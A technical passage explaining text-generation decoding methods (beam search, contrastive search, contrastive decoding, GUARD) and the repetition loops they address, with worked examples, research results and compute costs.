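These explanations cover why the mode can be bad, but not why narrow beams work so well. Meister and colleagues suggest that beam search has a useful bias of its own. They measure how unexpected a token is by its surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 0.7 has a surprisal of 0.36, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. According to a hypothesis from cognitive science called uniform information density, people prefer sentences that spread surprisal evenly. This hypothesis explains why many speakers keep the optional "that" in "How big is the family that you cook for?" The "that" signals the start of the relative clause, so the next word doesn't have to both signal the clause and add new content.

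To connect this with decoding, Meister and colleagues added a penalty to the score of a text:

score(y) = log P(y | x) − λ × Σ (u_t − min u_t)²

Here u_t is the surprisal of the token at step t, min u_t is the surprisal of the most probable token at the same step, and the sum runs over all steps. With λ = 0, the best-scoring text is the mode. As λ grows without limit, the penalty for departing from the most probable token at any step outweighs any gain in the text's overall probability, and the result is greedy decoding. A version of the penalty defined for sets of texts gives beam search.

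In the example above, the empty translation scores −6.91 without the penalty, higher than the 20-token translation's −7.13. If each of the 20 tokens is the most probable at its step, the 20-token translation has no penalty. The empty translation's log probability is 6.91 − 0.36 = 6.55 below that of the best first token. With λ = 0.1, its penalty is 0.1 × 6.55² = 4.29, which lowers its score to −11.20, so the 20-token translation now scores higher.

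If narrow beams work because they avoid uneven surprisal, then exact search should also work when it penalizes uneven surprisal. With a suitable penalty weight λ, exact search came close to the BLEU of the best beam search. Penalties also helped wide beams. On 1,000 English-to-French sentences, BLEU with ordinary beam search fell from 36.42 at a width of 5 to 14.66 at a width of 500. It stayed at about 36 with the more successful penalties and was 35.11 with length normalization.

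The evidence that evenness itself helps is weaker. Meister and colleagues also tried penalizing the variance of surprisal and the differences in surprisal between neighboring tokens. These penalties measure uniformity most directly, but they performed worst of all those tried. The better ones also penalize high surprisal, so the benefit may come mainly from avoiding a few very improbable tokens, which would be enough to rule out empty translations and copies.

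### Repetition in open-ended text

A translation has to follow its source, but a story or an article can continue in many ways. In such open-ended text, even a fairly narrow search for high probability tends to make the text bland or stuck in repetition, a failure called degeneration. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a low value means predictable text.

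| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, b = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, τ = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Unmodified sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The typical token had a probability of about 0.68 in beam search text and 0.08 in human text. Search errors can't explain the repetition, because human text is far less probable than the text beam search found. Wider beams produced fewer repetitive passages, but largely because the passages got shorter. In one example, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the prompt at widths of 64 and above, much like a translation model whose most probable output is empty.

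Repeating a phrase also tends to make it more probable. When Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the same phrase again and again, its probability rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length, and even for phrases drawn at random. Greedy decoding can't escape such a loop, since each pass makes the repeated tokens more probable. Beam search can't easily escape it either, because it compares any text that breaks off with texts that lose almost no probability by continuing the loop.

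Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious and so regularly use less predictable, more informative words. They thought larger models trained in the same way were unlikely to solve the problem. In their comparison, the probabilities of human tokens varied much more than those of beam search tokens. This limits the uniform-information account, because it suggests that the probabilities in a text can be too even as well as too uneven.

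### Beam width in recent translation models

The results on wide beams come from models built between 2016 and 2020. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested two newer ones: NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, and Tower+, a general language model further trained for translation. When NLLB-200 translated from English, widening the beam to 7 improved translations into about half of the 124 target languages. The best width varied a lot between languages. Because of the older findings, Hirak and colleagues tested no widths above 7, so their results don't show whether very wide beams still fail.

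Larger gains in probability do not always bring larger gains in quality. Hirak and colleagues compared beam search with a width of 7 to greedy decoding for 364 language pairs, and looked for features of the languages that predicted the gains. With NLLB-200, target languages with less text on the web had larger gains in probability but smaller gains in quality. This is likely because the model's probabilities are less reliable for languages it has seen less of, so a more probable translation is less often a better one. However, the features explained only 9 percent of the variation in quality gains, compared with 53 percent for probability gains.

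### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less common as models grew and as developers trained them on better examples of following instructions. It returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most developers recommend a fairly high temperature for these models to avoid loops, which amounts to advice against greedy decoding. The paper cites the pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

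Pipis and colleagues ran open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They counted an answer as looping if it repeated some sequence of 30 words or word fragments at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Harder problems caused more loops. In a family of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the smallest looped in 76 percent of its low-temperature answers and the largest in 37 percent. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it had learned from, looped in 4 percent. If the small model had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, it would loop no more than the teacher, so the researchers attribute the difference to errors in learning.

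They describe how such an error can cause a loop. Suppose the training examples take the correct next step 70 percent of the time and go back to the start 30 percent of the time. Going back is easy to learn, but the model hasn't learned which of five possible steps is correct, so it divides the 0.7 evenly among them. Each step gets 0.14 and going back gets 0.3. Greedy decoding then goes back every time, even though the model gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7.

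Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small transformer that had to find a path through a graph with five branches. Greedy decoding succeeded in 5.5 percent of cases, while guessing would have succeeded in 20 percent. When the training examples included some exploration of wrong branches, the model succeeded in 72 percent of cases at a temperature of 1. Its paths were still 2.7 times as long as those of a model without learning errors, so a higher temperature reduces the problem without correcting the model's probabilities.

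Better training can make greedy decoding more reliable, at least in a simple case. In another version of the task, the training examples showed a search that chose among the five branches at random and started again after a wrong one. Greedy decoding kept returning to the same branches and succeeded in 44 percent of cases. When the training examples slightly favored untried branches, greedy decoding succeeded in every case.

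The self-reinforcement that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2 also appears in reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues show that very little training data can cause it. When they made one in every thousand training examples an endless loop, the model's behavior at the start of a path barely changed, but after several passes through a loop, the probability of another pass rose toward 1.

In *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues tested a wider range of models on 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped on 62 percent of the problems. Two closed models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on 4.7 and 5.3 percent with their reasoning modes on. Neither of these two models looped on AIME problems from 2025, so their higher rates reflect the choice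 of problems.

The loops were of two kinds. All types of model produced numerical loops, which repeat the same digits, but statement loops, which repeat whole sentences, were common only in reasoning models. Before a statement loop, the model typically got stuck and kept making new attempts that began with words like "But" or "Wait". These attempts went over the same ideas in different words, so the reasoning had become circular before the text began to repeat.

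Duan and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how often it looped, but Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less. The results may differ because the groups compared different models. In Duan and colleagues' results, looping falls from 62 to 50 percent as size increases among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but stays near 30 percent for Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both groups found that raising the temperature reduces loops. Duan and colleagues still saw numerical loops at a temperature of 1, and they warn that higher temperatures often make reasoning less accurate.

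## Contrastive search step by step

Contrastive search reduces repetition without random sampling, whereas raising the temperature makes loops rarer by increasing the chance of drawing less probable tokens. At each step, contrastive search compares the k most probable tokens and lowers each one's score according to how closely it resembles something already in the text. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for open-ended text such as articles and conversations.

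### The rule

For a text x and a candidate next token v, the score is:

score(v) = (1 − α) × p(v | x) − α × max_j s(h_v, h_j)

The program computes this score for the k most probable tokens, the candidate pool, and adds the token with the highest score to the text. The first term contains the candidate's probability, p(v | x). The second term, the degeneration penalty, uses the cosine similarity, s, between the candidate's representation, h_v, and the representation of the earlier token at position j, h_j. A token's representation is the vector of numbers that the network's last layer computes for it. The penalty takes the highest similarity between the candidate and any earlier token, including those in the prompt. The setting α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each term gets.

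Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

A token's representation depends on both the token and the text before it, so the same word can have different representations in two places, and different words can have similar ones. The penalty therefore covers more than exact repeats. It uses the highest similarity, not the average, so one close match anywhere in the earlier text is enough to make the penalty large.

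The forward pass that gives the next-token probabilities computes representations only for tokens already in the text. To get a candidate's representation, the program has to add the candidate to the text and run the model again. The whole procedure looks like this:

1. Run the prompt through the model to get a representation of every token and the next-token probabilities.
2. Take the k most probable tokens as candidates.
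3. Append each candidate to its own copy of the text and run the model on it. This gives the candidate's representation and also the probabilities of whatever would follow it.
4. Compare each candidate's representation with those of all earlier tokens, and note the highest similarity.
5. Compute the scores, keep the best candidate and discard the others.
6. Return to step 2, using the probabilities that step 3 has already computed for the winner.

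At each step, contrastive search examines k continuations of a single text, keeps one and discards the others, whereas beam search keeps b texts. Contrastive search is the same as greedy decoding when k = 1 or α = 0. Su and colleagues typically set k between 3 and 10, so each new token requires several runs of the model, compared with one for greedy decoding.

### A worked example

Suppose that k = 3 and α = 0.6. The most probable candidate closely resembles an earlier token, and the other two don't:

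| Candidate | Probability | Highest similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.95 = −0.37 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.40 = −0.12 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.35 = −0.17 |

Contrastive search chooses the second candidate. Greedy decoding would have chosen the first and perhaps started a loop. The third is the least similar to the earlier text, but its advantage of 0.05 over the second is too small to make up for its lower probability.

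Now suppose that the model gives nearly all tokens similar representations, so that every candidate looks like a repeat:

| Candidate | Probability | Highest similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.20 − 0.582 = −0.382 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.12 − 0.576 = −0.456 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.04 − 0.570 = −0.530 |

The penalties are large but almost equal, so they lower all three scores by about the same amount and the most probable token is chosen. Contrastive search then makes the same choice as greedy decoding but uses several times as much computation. The method works only if the model's representations differ enough to give the candidates clearly different penalties.

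### The first experiment and SimCTG training

Su and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the representations of tokens in the same sentence were above 0.95. Representations that occupy a narrow part of the available space, as these do, are called anisotropic, and those that spread out evenly are called isotropic. Su and colleagues argued that anisotropy was an underlying cause of repetition, and they designed a form of further training, SimCTG, to make the representations isotropic.

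SimCTG adds an extra term to the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The term is the average, over all pairs of tokens at different positions in a text, of:

max(0, ρ − 1 + s(h_i, h_j))

The margin ρ worked best at 0.5. At that setting, a pair of representations adds to the loss only if its similarity is above 0.5, so a pair at 0.95 adds 0.45 and a pair at 0.40 adds nothing. Training therefore pushes similar representations apart only until their similarity falls to 0.5. With ρ = 0, the extra term is always zero.

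To test the method, Su and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, once in the ordinary way and once with SimCTG. Both models then continued 32-token passages for 128 more tokens. Contrastive search used k = 8 and α = 0.6. The researchers measured diversity by calculating the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were not repeats and multiplying them together. They also measured MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones and reaches 1 when their distributions match.

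| Training | Decoding method | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy decoding | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary | Beam search, b = 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary | Contrastive search | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| SimCTG | Beam search, b = 10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| SimCTG | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SimCTG | Contrastive search | 0.95 | 0.94 |
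| Human text | | 0.95 | 1.00 |

For this model, contrastive search needed SimCTG training, which raised its MAUVE score from 0.18 to 0.94. The training barely helped beam search, which kept repeating itself even after SimCTG had spread out the model's representations. This counts against the idea that anisotropy alone causes repetition.

Contrastive search leads nucleus sampling by a small margin in MAUVE and a larger one in perplexity. Its text had a perplexity of 18, compared with 24 for human text and 47 for nucleus sampling, so the sampled text contained many more surprising tokens than human text did. On a scale from 1 to 5, human graders gave contrastive search with SimCTG 3.57 for fluency and 3.25 for coherence, and gave nucleus sampling from the same model 3.34 and 2.96. Without SimCTG, contrastive search scored 2.29 for fluency.

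Contrary to the theory, contrastive search did better than greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling in a test on Chinese conversations, even with a model that had no SimCTG training. Su and colleagues found that this model's representations were already fairly isotropic, which they attributed to the Chinese language model.

### Only two models had the defect

Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, corrected this explanation later the same year. They measured the isotropy of 38 models in 16 languages, with 117 million to 30 billion parameters. Their score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the tokens of a text. GPT-2 small scored 0.10 and GPT-2 medium 0.25, but GPT-2 large scored 0.70 and the largest GPT-2 0.72. Every other model scored above 0.50, including other English models as small as GPT-2 small. Earlier claims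 that left-to-right language models are anisotropic had rested on GPT-2 small alone. Su and Collier don't know why the two smaller GPT-2 models scored so low, but they suggest that the training data or the starting values might be the cause.

The finding made contrastive search far more practical, because retraining a very large model with SimCTG would have been too expensive. Su and Collier also confirmed how the method fails. In GPT-2 small and medium, the penalties of the five candidates hardly differed at any point in the text, as in the second worked example. They differed much more in the two larger models. Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues reported the same split in *Adaptive Contrastive Search* (2024). On news articles, text from contrastive search had a diversity of 94 percent with GPT-2 large and under 4 percent with GPT-2 medium.

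The other models are isotropic only in a loose sense, though. An isotropy score of 0.70 means an average similarity of 0.30, whereas in a space of 1,000 dimensions, 95 percent of randomly chosen pairs of vectors have a similarity below about 0.05. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares transformers with this kind of random baseline and finds that their similarities are much too high to come from an even spread. It attributes the crowding to self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares tokens with each other. The two papers can both be right, because contrastive search can work without an even spread as long as the candidates' penalties differ.

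It is also unclear whether anisotropy is a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that it may reflect a useful simplification, in which the model represents language with fewer dimensions than it has available. Cosine similarity raises a more practical worry. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the similarity between any two tokens in the transformers it examined. If that holds for the model in use, the degeneration penalty depends mostly on those few dimensions, which may have little to do with meaning.

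### Results without special training

Su and Collier then tested contrastive search on unmodified models. GPT-2 large continued the openings of web pages by up to 200 tokens, with k = 5 and α = 0.6. On two automatic measures, contrastive search was about as good as nucleus sampling, with 93 percent against 94 for diversity and 87 against 88 out of 100 for MAUVE. It did much better on a new measure of coherence, the average log probability per token that Meta's OPT model gives the continuation. Contrastive search scored −1.52 and nucleus sampling −2.88, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.22 and 0.06. But greedy decoding got the second-best coherence score by repeating itself, so this measure is informative only for comparing texts that are equally diverse.

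Five graders compared pairs of continuations of 200 openings, each either generated by GPT-2 large or taken from the real web page. They preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling in 64 percent of comparisons, preferred nucleus sampling in 20 percent, and were undecided in the rest. Against top-k sampling, the split was 69 to 17. Against the real web page, they preferred contrastive search in 20 percent of comparisons and the web page in 22 percent, and were undecided in 58 percent.

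Graders preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling in all 16 languages that Su and Collier tested, by margins from 48–31 in Hindi to 93–2 in Chinese. They showed no significant preference between contrastive search and human text in 12 languages, and preferred the human text in the other four (Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Russian). However, the continuations were at most 64 tokens long, which gives a model little room to contradict itself or drift off topic.

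The graders judged coherence, fluency and interest, but did not check facts. Su and Collier present a passage about the company DeepMind as an example of contrastive search staying factual, but it names an "Andy Ng" as co-founder and chief technology officer, and no such person held that post. The text from nucleus sampling was worse because it drifted into the topic of computer viruses. The penalty can help keep text on topic, but not make it accurate.

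The results were mixed on tasks with a more definite answer. CodeGen models wrote programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests. OPT models summarized news articles from XSum, given two examples, and translated from German to English, given eight.

| Task and measure | Model | Beam search, b = 4 | Nucleus sampling | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the tests | CodeGen 350M | 14.6% | 5.1% | 15.2% |
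| Programs that pass the tests | CodeGen 2B | 18.9% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | OPT 2.7B | 20.4 | 14.6 | 23.1 |
| Translation (BLEU) | OPT 1.3B | 8.5 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | OPT 2.7B | 14.6 | 8.4 | 13.5 |

Contrastive search beat nucleus sampling in every comparison in this table. On code, it solved only one more problem out of 164 than beam search with the smaller model and five more with the larger. Su and Collier didn't include greedy decoding in the code test, so the gain from the penalty is unknown. Beam search was slightly better on translation, which gains little from variety. For code and translation, Su and Collier lowered α to 0.4 and k to 3, which brings the method closer to greedy decoding.

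### Contrastive decoding, a different method

Contrastive decoding has a confusingly similar name. Contrastive search compares a candidate with the earlier text, using one model. Contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced, compares the probabilities that two models give to the same candidate. One is a large model, the "expert", and the other a small model of the same family, the "amateur". The score of a token is:

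score(v) = log p_expert(v | x) − log p_amateur(v | x)

The idea is that small models have the same faults as large ones, such as repetition and vagueness, but to a greater degree. Subtracting the amateur's log probability from the expert's should therefore remove these faults and leave what only the expert has learned. Suppose that, in a sentence about Barack Obama's birth, the expert gives "Hawaii" a probability of 0.40 because the word has just appeared, and gives "1961" 0.10. The amateur repeats more and has learned less, so it gives them 0.50 and 0.01. "Hawaii" then scores ln(0.40 / 0.50) = −0.22 and "1961" scores ln(0.10 / 0.01) = 2.30, so "1961", the new fact, ranks higher.

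This score works badly on its own because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, however small they are. In an example from Li and colleagues, the meaningless token "NetMessage" gets the highest score because its probability is 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert but only 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a tenth of the most probable token's. When the expert is nearly certain, only one token qualifies, so the amateur has no influence. Removing this cutoff lowered MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.01.

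Li and colleagues combined the score with a beam search of width 5, so contrastive decoding is closely related to both methods in this reference. Their graders judged its text more coherent than nucleus sampling's 2.6 times as often as they judged it less coherent. It had no such advantage on summaries, where using a small summarizing model as the amateur gave lower ROUGE scores than ordinary beam search. Li and colleagues explain that on such tasks the most probable outputs of both models are good, so subtracting the amateur removes quality as well as faults. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) cites later work in which the method outperformed greedy decoding and nucleus sampling on reasoning tasks without further training.

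### Where MAUVE and human judges disagree

*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compares the two methods on the same prompts. Both used the largest GPT-2 as the main model, and contrastive decoding also used GPT-2 small as the amateur. Four native speakers judged which text in each pair, from 150 prompts, a human was more likely to have written.

| Type of text | MAUVE, search | MAUVE, decoding | Judges preferred search | Judges preferred decoding |
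|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 84.1 | 92.2 | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| Wikipedia | 78.0 | 91.5 | 65.0% | 33.0% |
| Stories | 84.7 | 93.2 | 67.0% | 32.0% |

Contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE for every type of text, but human judges preferred contrastive search about two to one. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE doesn't reflect human preferences. Su is also lead author on the paper that introduced contrastive search, so an independent check matters.

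Garces Arias and colleagues built an extreme variant of contrastive search that scored higher on MAUVE than the original for all three types of text. But five native speakers found the original more coherent in 48 percent of pairs and the variant more coherent in 16 percent. The researchers also found that which method scored better on MAUVE could depend on where they cut off the texts before comparing them.

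MAUVE values also differ between papers. Su and Xu report a MAUVE of 84.7 for contrastive search on stories, while *Momentum Decoding* (Lan, Su and colleagues, 2022) reports 51.8 with the same model. The diversity and coherence scores in the two papers are identical to the second decimal, so the texts were probably the same and the difference must come from how each group ran MAUVE. MAUVE can still detect gross failures, as in the first experiment, where it fell to 0.18 for text that the human graders also disliked. But it is unreliable for ranking methods that all produce fluent text, so the first paper's lead of 0.94 over 0.92 is weak evidence.

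### Limits of the rule

Contrastive search looks only one token ahead, and it chooses a token without using the next-token probabilities it computes there. In the original toy model, it runs the model on both "red" (0.55) and "old" (0.45), so it computes the 0.90 probability of "town" after "old" before it chooses. Beam search would use that probability, but the contrastive search score leaves it out. With α = 0.6, contrastive search picks "old" only if its highest similarity happens to be at least 0.07 lower than that of "red".

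A short look-ahead also makes loops hard to recognize. The first word of a sentence that is about to repeat may look just like a harmless second mention of a name. Contrastive search penalizes both equally, although only the first leads to a loop.

Good text repeats many words on purpose, and the penalty applies to them as well. Suppose that a name has a similarity of 0.90 to its earlier mention and that the best alternative has 0.40. With α = 0.6, the name wins only if its probability is more than 0.75 higher, because 0.6 × 0.50 / 0.4 = 0.75. If the model gives the name 0.95 and the alternative 0.03, the name is chosen. If it gives them 0.60 and 0.20, the alternative wins, even though the name is three times as likely under the model. Su and colleagues point out that their method keeps reasonable repetitions, and one of their samples mentions Tetris three times in a few sentences. This works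 when the model is confident, but when several continuations are plausible, the rule favors new words even if the text doesn't need them.

The setting α decides how often this happens. At α = 0.4, the same name would need a lead of only 0.33. Program code must often reuse the same variable names, which may be why a lower α suited it. But α is fixed for the whole text, while the right penalty for repetition changes from one token to the next. Garces Arias and colleagues found that very low values bring back repetition and very high values make the text incoherent, even with a moderate k.

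The penalty changes the choice of token in a minority of steps. Lan and colleagues found that contrastive search chose the token greedy decoding would have chosen at the same point in 68 to 73 percent of steps, compared with 42 to 49 percent for nucleus sampling.

### Adaptive contrastive search and its successors

Momentum decoding, which Lan and colleagues proposed, intervenes even less often. It follows greedy decoding until the most probable token is one that has already appeared in the text. It then compares the top five candidates, subtracting from each one's probability a penalty that grows with the length of the sequence it would repeat. The penalty is 0.2 for a single repeated token, 0.6 for two in a row, 0.8 for three and 1.0 for four or more. Since no probability exceeds 1, a token that extends a repeat to four tokens loses to any candidate that is new to the text. The small penalty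 for a single repeated token means the method interferes less with legitimate repetition, such as that of a name. It requires no extra runs of the model because the penalty depends only on the tokens. Human judges preferred contrastive search to momentum decoding on news, 51 percent to 41 percent, and had no clear preference on Wikipedia articles.

Adaptive contrastive search keeps the cosine penalty but sets k and α anew at every step. Garces Arias and colleagues base both on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty that is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The program subtracts the median entropy of the previous steps from the current entropy, divides by the highest possible value, and converts the result into settings:

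δ = arctanh((H_now − H_median) / H_max)

k = 5 + 10 × e^δ / (e^δ + 1)

The formula for α is e^δ / (e^δ + 1), where δ is computed from the k candidates alone. When uncertainty is typical, δ is 0, so k is 10 and α is 0.5. Suppose the median entropy among ten candidates has been 1.0, out of a maximum of ln 10, or about 2.3. If the entropy falls to 0.1 because the model is almost sure of the next token, α drops to 0.40, and the model is more likely to choose that token even if it repeats earlier text. If the entropy rises to 2.0, α rises to 0.61. The number of candidates, k, changes less. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, doubling the entropy from 2.5 to 5 raises k only from 10 to about 11.

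The results don't show a clear benefit. Judges found the adaptive version more coherent on news, by 31 percent to 24, but preferred the fixed version on Wikipedia articles, 37 to 35, and on stories, 41 to 32. The paper also reports that the adaptive version led overall, 37 to 31. That can't be right, because its share was below 37 percent on all three kinds of text. On fluency, judges rated most pairs as ties. Adapting the settings also didn't make GPT-2 medium work well. Diversity on news rose from 4 to 50 percent, but the coherence score fell to −6.2, far worse than the −2.6 of nucleus sampling with the largest GPT-2. The main gain is that no one has to tune α and k, though generation is slower.

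Ding, Garces Arias and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, moved to newer models of about 7 billion parameters and dropped cosine similarity. They argue that it penalizes tokens that are only related in meaning to earlier ones. GUARD multiplies a candidate's probability by α once for each time the token has already appeared. With α = 0.5, a token with probability 0.6 that has appeared twice scores 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15, and loses to a new token with probability 0.2. Like momentum decoding, this needs no look-ahead. Both k and α adapt to entropy. The method averages entropy over the whole text and also compares recent steps, so that one odd step has less effect.

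Their scores for Qwen2.5-7B on Wikipedia articles also show how the older methods fare on a newer model:

| Method | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 17.0 | 48.3 |
| Contrastive search, k = 5 | 72.1 | 80.5 |
| Contrastive search, k = 10 | 78.7 | 73.5 |
| Adaptive contrastive search | 81.6 | 78.8 |
| Sampling, τ = 0.9 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| GUARD | 92.9 | 90.8 |
| Human text | 93.8 | 100 |

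With k = 5, contrastive search had a diversity of 89 percent on such articles with the largest GPT-2, but only 72 percent with the model tested here, so settings that suit one model don't necessarily suit another. Human judges preferred GUARD to adaptive contrastive search by 58 percent to 42 on coherence and 53 to 47 on fluency. However, because GUARD counts earlier uses, it penalizes even a common word such as "the" more heavily each time it appears. With α = 0.5, ten uses cut the word's probability by a factor of about 1,000. Ding and colleagues tested texts of at most 256 tokens, in which this penalty has less time to build up and harm the text.

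Other researchers have reused single parts of the method. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) compares candidates with the tokens of stories the model has already written for the same prompt. This makes the new story differ from the earlier ones, instead of reducing repetition within it. *AdaDec* (2025), a method for writing code, decodes greedily while the model is confident and uses look-ahead to rerank several candidates only when the entropy passes a threshold.

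Most of these experiments used base models, which have learned only to continue text. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tried contrastive search on three chat models that developers had also trained on human preferences. They measured how well a model's probabilities separate its good answers from its bad ones in question answering, summarization, translation and coding. A score of 100 means that discarding the answers with the lowest probability works as well as discarding the worst answers. Contrastive search scored 21.6, 24.0 and 31.4 on the three models, and beam search scored 18.7, 14.0 and 26.5. Greedy decoding was less than one point behind contrastive search on each model. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that contrastive search does well because repetition makes models overconfident, and contrastive search reduces repetition without changing the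 model's probabilities.

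## What extra candidates cost in arithmetic, memory and time

Greedy decoding runs the model on one new token for every token it adds to the text. Beam search runs it on b new tokens, one for each partial text, and contrastive search runs it on k, one for each candidate. The arithmetic therefore grows in proportion to b or k. Memory and time often grow much less, because candidates can share stored results and a processor serving a single user spends most of its time waiting for data.

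### Arithmetic per token

A forward pass uses nearly all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For each token, the processor multiplies each of these weights by some value and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token, or about 16 billion for a model with 8 billion weights. Comparing the new token with the earlier ones adds little to this until the text gets very long.

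For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of T tokens, the totals are roughly:

- greedy decoding: 2N × (P + T)
- beam search: 2N × (P + bT)
- contrastive search: 2N × (P + kT)

Contrastive search with k candidates needs k passes per token, not k + 1, because the chosen candidate's pass also produces the probabilities for the next step. The search discards the results of the other k − 1 passes once it has chosen a candidate.

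The prompt counts only once in each formula, so the total can rise by much less than a factor of b. With a 3,584-token prompt, a 512-token answer and four beams, the model processes 3,584 + 4 × 512 = 5,632 tokens instead of 4,096, or 37.5 percent more. With a 100-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer, it processes 8,100 instead of 2,100, or 3.9 times as many.

Choosing among the candidates takes little arithmetic. With four beams and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, beam search ranks roughly half a million scores per step. Contrastive search with k = 5 compares the vectors of five candidate tokens with those of all earlier tokens. If the text has 4,096 tokens and each vector has 4,096 numbers, this takes about 0.17 billion operations, compared with more than 80 billion for running the model on the five candidates.

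### Why time grows more slowly

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which keep the weights in memory and move them to the arithmetic units for every pass. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center GPU, can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory and perform up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In the time it takes the H100 to read one 16-bit (two-byte) weight, it could therefore do about 590 operations, but a single new token requires only two operations per weight.

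The time for one step is approximately:

time ≈ max(bytes read / memory bandwidth, operations / arithmetic speed) + overhead

With one new token per step, reading the weights takes almost all of this time. The GPU reads the weights once and applies them to every beam or candidate. In theory, the H100 could process about 295 tokens in one pass before the arithmetic took longer than reading the weights. Real programs reach the limit earlier because they never use the full arithmetic speed. The overhead is the time the GPU spends waiting for the program that controls it, and it can exceed both other terms.

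This works only if the program runs the candidates together as a batch. A program that runs them one after another uses less memory but reads the weights b or k times per step, so its running time grows in proportion.

### One user on one GPU

The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 16 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory. The GPU needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read them. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models to many users, similarly put the GPU's time per step for a Llama model of this size at about 5 milliseconds in good conditions.

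The key-value cache takes memory in addition to the weights. The model has 32 layers, and each one stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes about 0.54 GB. *Efficient Beam Search for Large Language Models Using Trie-Based Decoding* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure for the weights of the earlier Llama 3 model, 15.7 GB. It reports 2.5 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text, more than twice what the model's dimensions imply, perhaps because that figure includes other working memory.

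If every candidate has its own copy of the cache, a step near the end of a 4,096-token text costs the following:

| Method | Data read | Time to read it | Time for arithmetic at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 16.5 GB | 4.9 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Beam search, b = 4 | 18.1 GB | 5.4 ms | 0.07 ms |
| Contrastive search, k = 5 | 18.7 GB | 5.6 ms | 0.09 ms |

Four beams take four times the arithmetic but only about 10 percent more reading, so the user should wait about 10 percent longer.

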